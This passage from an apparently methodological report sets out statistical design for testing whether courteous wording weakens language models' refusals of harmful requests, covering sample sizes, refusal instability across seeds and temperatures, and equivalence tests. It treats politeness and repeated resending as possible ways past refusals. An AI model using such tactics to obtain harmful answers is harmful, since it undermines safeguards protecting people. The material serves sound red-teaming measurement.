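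The third option is a mixed logistic model, which is useful when an experiment has several markers, models and sentence forms. In its simplest form, with x = 1 for a polite prompt and 0 for a control prompt, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{compliance})}{P(\text{refusal})} = \alpha + a_i + (\gamma + g_i)\,x$$

The term a_i accounts for differences in compliance between requests, and g_i lets the effect of courtesy vary by request. The typical effect, γ, is in log-odds, so researchers must convert it to percentage points to estimate Δ. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses a similar statistical model with one adjustment for each test item and another for each training run.

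Mixed logistic models can fail to fit when the data vary too little, which is a real risk if a language model refuses nearly everything. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) could not fit one to its results and had to model the probability of a correct answer directly. A bootstrap is probably the safest main analysis for a courtesy experiment, with the mixed model as a check.

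### How many requests?

The number of requests needed depends on the effect, Δ, and on p_c, the share of requests whose outcome changes in either direction. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a medical study, used the standard formula to plan a comparison of two screening tests:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_c} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_c - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

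The first z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

Suppose courtesy raises compliance from 5% to 8% and 6% of requests change outcome, 4.5% towards compliance and 1.5% towards refusal. With one response per version, the experiment needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.06} + 0.84\sqrt{0.0591}\right)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 520$$

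Detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 3,140 requests if 4% of them change outcome between conditions. Miller's more general formula gives nearly the same answers, about 515 requests for a three-point rise and 3,130 for a one-point rise. Without pairing, detecting the three-point rise would take about 1,060 requests in each condition.

Existing test sets are small by this standard. StrongREJECT's 313 prompts are enough to detect an effect of about 3.9 points if 6% of outcomes change. OR-Bench's 600 harmful prompts are enough to detect the three-point effect but far too few to detect a one-point effect.

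Collecting more responses per request can reduce the number of requests needed. If courtesy had the same effect on every request, collecting ten responses per version would reduce the number of requests from 3,140 to about 310, for the same total number of responses. That is the best case, because courtesy can't have the same effect on a request the model always refuses as on one it refuses half the time.

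### How much do refusals vary by chance?

These calculations depend on how many outcomes change, and some change even when the prompt stays the same. Larsen (2025) measured this in *The Instability of Safety* with 876 harmful prompts and four open models. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label varied across the five seeds.

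| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

At temperature 1, resending many of these prompts without adding "please" could therefore turn a refusal into an answer.

Even temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Qwen2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds for only 154 prompts (17.6%), probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also gave mixed labels to identical responses, for 9 of those 154 prompts and for only 1 of the 643 prompts where Llama's responses were identical.

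An effect of courtesy smaller than the 12 to 24 points in the table could still be detectable, because random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out. The table's figures also overstate how often two runs disagree, because a prompt counts as unstable if any of five responses differs. In Larsen's separate analysis of Llama, a single response matched the most common label among the five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This implies that two responses to the same prompt would get different labels about 2–3% of the time at temperature 0 and roughly 13–19% at temperature 1. Merging the three labels into two would lower those figures, perhaps to around 10% at temperature 1.

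If 10% of outcomes change by chance, two runs of the same 520 plain prompts can easily differ by up to 2.7 percentage points in overall compliance. Detecting a three-point effect would then take about 870 requests instead of 520, and detecting a one-point effect about 7,850 instead of 3,140. The smaller numbers assume that only 4% to 6% of requests change, which is reasonable for some models at temperature 0 but optimistic at higher temperatures.

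Setting the temperature to 0 can hide or exaggerate an effect, and Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it complies, and courtesy raises the chance of a compliant opening from 30% to 40%. At temperature 1, compliance rises by 10 percentage points. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likelier opening, so it refuses with or without courtesy. An increase from 45% to 55% would look like a change from never complying to always complying. Researchers should use the temperature that users get and reduce noise by collecting more responses.

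The temperature should also be the same in every condition, because it affects how models word their refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 75.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals opened with a stock phrase at temperature 1, compared with 51.1% at temperature 2. A judge that searches for stock phrases would miss more refusals at the higher temperature.

The amount of data needed also depends on the type of request. Larsen found that copyright requests were much less stable than others, with 89% of them getting the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 runs. A test set with many such requests would need to be larger, and any courtesy effect found with it might not apply to requests for help with a crime.

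#### Testing a model against itself

Researchers can measure the noise by sending every control prompt twice and analysing the two runs as if one had used polite prompts. Kaplan calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. Across 40 models and settings, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest questions, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points. A courtesy experiment with that many requests could miss an effect as large as any that Vinay and colleagues found.

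Repeating both versions also makes it possible to test the claim that courtesy weakens refusals in some cases, even if the average effect is zero. The quantity to calculate is how often a control response and a polite response disagree, minus the average disagreement within each condition. If the responses are independent once the request is fixed, the expected result is

$$p_i(1-q_i) + q_i(1-p_i) - \big[p_i(1-p_i) + q_i(1-q_i)\big] = (q_i-p_i)^2$$

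Averaged over all the requests, disagreement between the conditions equals disagreement within them only if courtesy affects none of the requests. For example, if courtesy raised the chance of compliance by 20 percentage points for half the requests and lowered it by 20 points for the others, the average effect on compliance would be zero, but disagreement would be 4 points higher between the conditions than within them. This would show that courtesy affects some requests, but identifying which ones would take many responses to each.

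### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect"

Suppose a researcher tests 200 requests, and courtesy turns five refusals into compliance and three compliant answers into refusals. Compliance rises by one percentage point, which is far from significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.73). But the experiment is too small to show whether courtesy matters, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.8. If the model originally complied with 5% of the requests, a rise of 3.8 points would mean about three quarters more harmful answers.

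To show that an effect is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, m, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject an increase of m or more and one to reject a decrease of m or more. As *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* explains, both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m.

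If the true difference is zero and 4% of requests change outcome, the number needed to rule out a difference beyond two points is

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.05} + z_{0.10})^2\,p_c}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.04}{0.02^2} \approx 860$$

The second z is 1.282 instead of 0.84 because the experiment can fail on either side of the margin, so 80% power allows a 10% risk of failure on each side. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84, which would give only 618 requests here and about a 60% chance of passing the test. Singh's published sample sizes are therefore too small for the stated power.

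Suppose that in a test of 860 requests, 18 refusals become compliance and 16 compliant answers become refusals when courtesy is added. The average effect is an increase in compliance of 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.3, which rules out a two-point increase. The experiment with 200 requests doesn't rule it out because its 90% interval reaches 3.3. If courtesy really did raise compliance by one point, ruling out a two-point increase would take about 2,470 requests, since the true effect would be closer to the two-point margin.

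A two-point margin also doesn't suit every model. A two-point increase hardly matters for a model that complies with 40% of borderline requests, but it would be a fivefold increase for one that answers only 0.5% of harmful requests. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a sensible example of how to choose a margin. It used 5 points because the gap between the two groups of models it studied was 30 to 48 points, then repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 to see whether the conclusion changed.

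An effect can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested twelve models on puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the languages for four of them, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points, within its equivalence margin of 10 points. A large courtesy experiment could find a rise of 0.5 points that is real but too small to worry a developer.

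Individual answers can change even when a model passes an equivalence test. Singh examined 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right.

### Many tests and many model versions

A study of ten courtesy markers on eight models involves 80 comparisons. If no marker has an effect, about four comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one is 98% if the tests are independent, so someone who reports only the strongest result will nearly always have a significant one to report.

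Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies either correction to every comparison, including those the user might not have planned to report.

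Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the sample needed. At Holm's strictest threshold, 0.000625, detecting the rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,210 requests instead of 520. It is often better to name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

Preregistration means publishing those choices before collecting the data. For a courtesy experiment, the plan should fix the models, markers, controls, requests, number of responses, judging rules and equivalence margin. It should also set when data collection will stop, since a researcher who keeps adding requests until p falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives. Singh's preregistered audit found no numerical margin stated in advance for any of the 16 eligible claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original.

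If researchers try 50 polite phrases and choose the one with the largest measured effect, that measurement will probably be too high, because chance is likely to have contributed to it. They should therefore choose the phrase using one set of requests and estimate its effect on a separate, held-out set. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run with seven groups of questions. The self-interest questions had shown a shift of about 18 points, but newly written questions on the same subject showed 12. Researchers should expect this kind of drop, although some of it could be chance because the preliminary estimate was very uncertain.

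Results should also hold on later versions of a model. Dobariya and Kumar's finding that rudeness improved GPT-4o's exam scores disappeared when they retested it. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in ChatGPT-5 reversed between two tests two months apart under the same model name. A courtesy study should record the exact model version and test date, and ideally keep some requests unpublished so that developers can't train on them before the next test.

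To find out whether an effect differs between two models, or between two versions of one model, researchers need to test the difference directly. A significant effect in one and a non-significant effect in the other does not prove that they differ. For example, if the first shows a rise of 3.0 points, give or take 2.1, and the second a rise of 1.5 points, give or take 2.1, only the first rise is significant. But the difference between them is 1.5 points, give or take 3.0 if the errors are independent, which is not significant.

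### What each result would support

The table applies to experiments that are large enough and use the controls and judging already described. "No difference" means the result passed an equivalence test, not just that it wasn't statistically significant.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Compliance is higher with courtesy than with matched filler | Courteous wording weakens this model's refusals of requests like these. If several markers show the same effect on held-out requests, that supports the average claim. The attack claim also needs an effect large enough to be useful. |
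| Courtesy and filler both change compliance, with no difference between them | Extra text affects refusals, and courtesy adds nothing detectable. |
| Rudeness differs from filler, but courtesy does not | Hostility changes refusals. A gap between polite and rude prompts is then no evidence that politeness weakens them. |
| Compliance rises for both harmful and harmless requests, by similar amounts in log-odds | Courtesy makes the model more willing to answer in general, without making it worse at recognising harm. It still gives more harmful answers. |
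| Only one model shifts | The effect depends on the model, provided that a direct test shows a difference between models. This counts against a general rule about chat models. |
| The reward margin for complying rises, but compliance does not | Preference training may favour complying with polite requests, but too weakly to matter, or something else in training cancels it out. A model trained harder on the same reward might behave differently. |
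| Compliance shows no difference between courtesy and the plain prompt, or between courtesy and filler | Any average effect is smaller than the margin for this model, marker and set of requests. This is good evidence against the average claim there, but courtesy could still change the answers to a few requests. |
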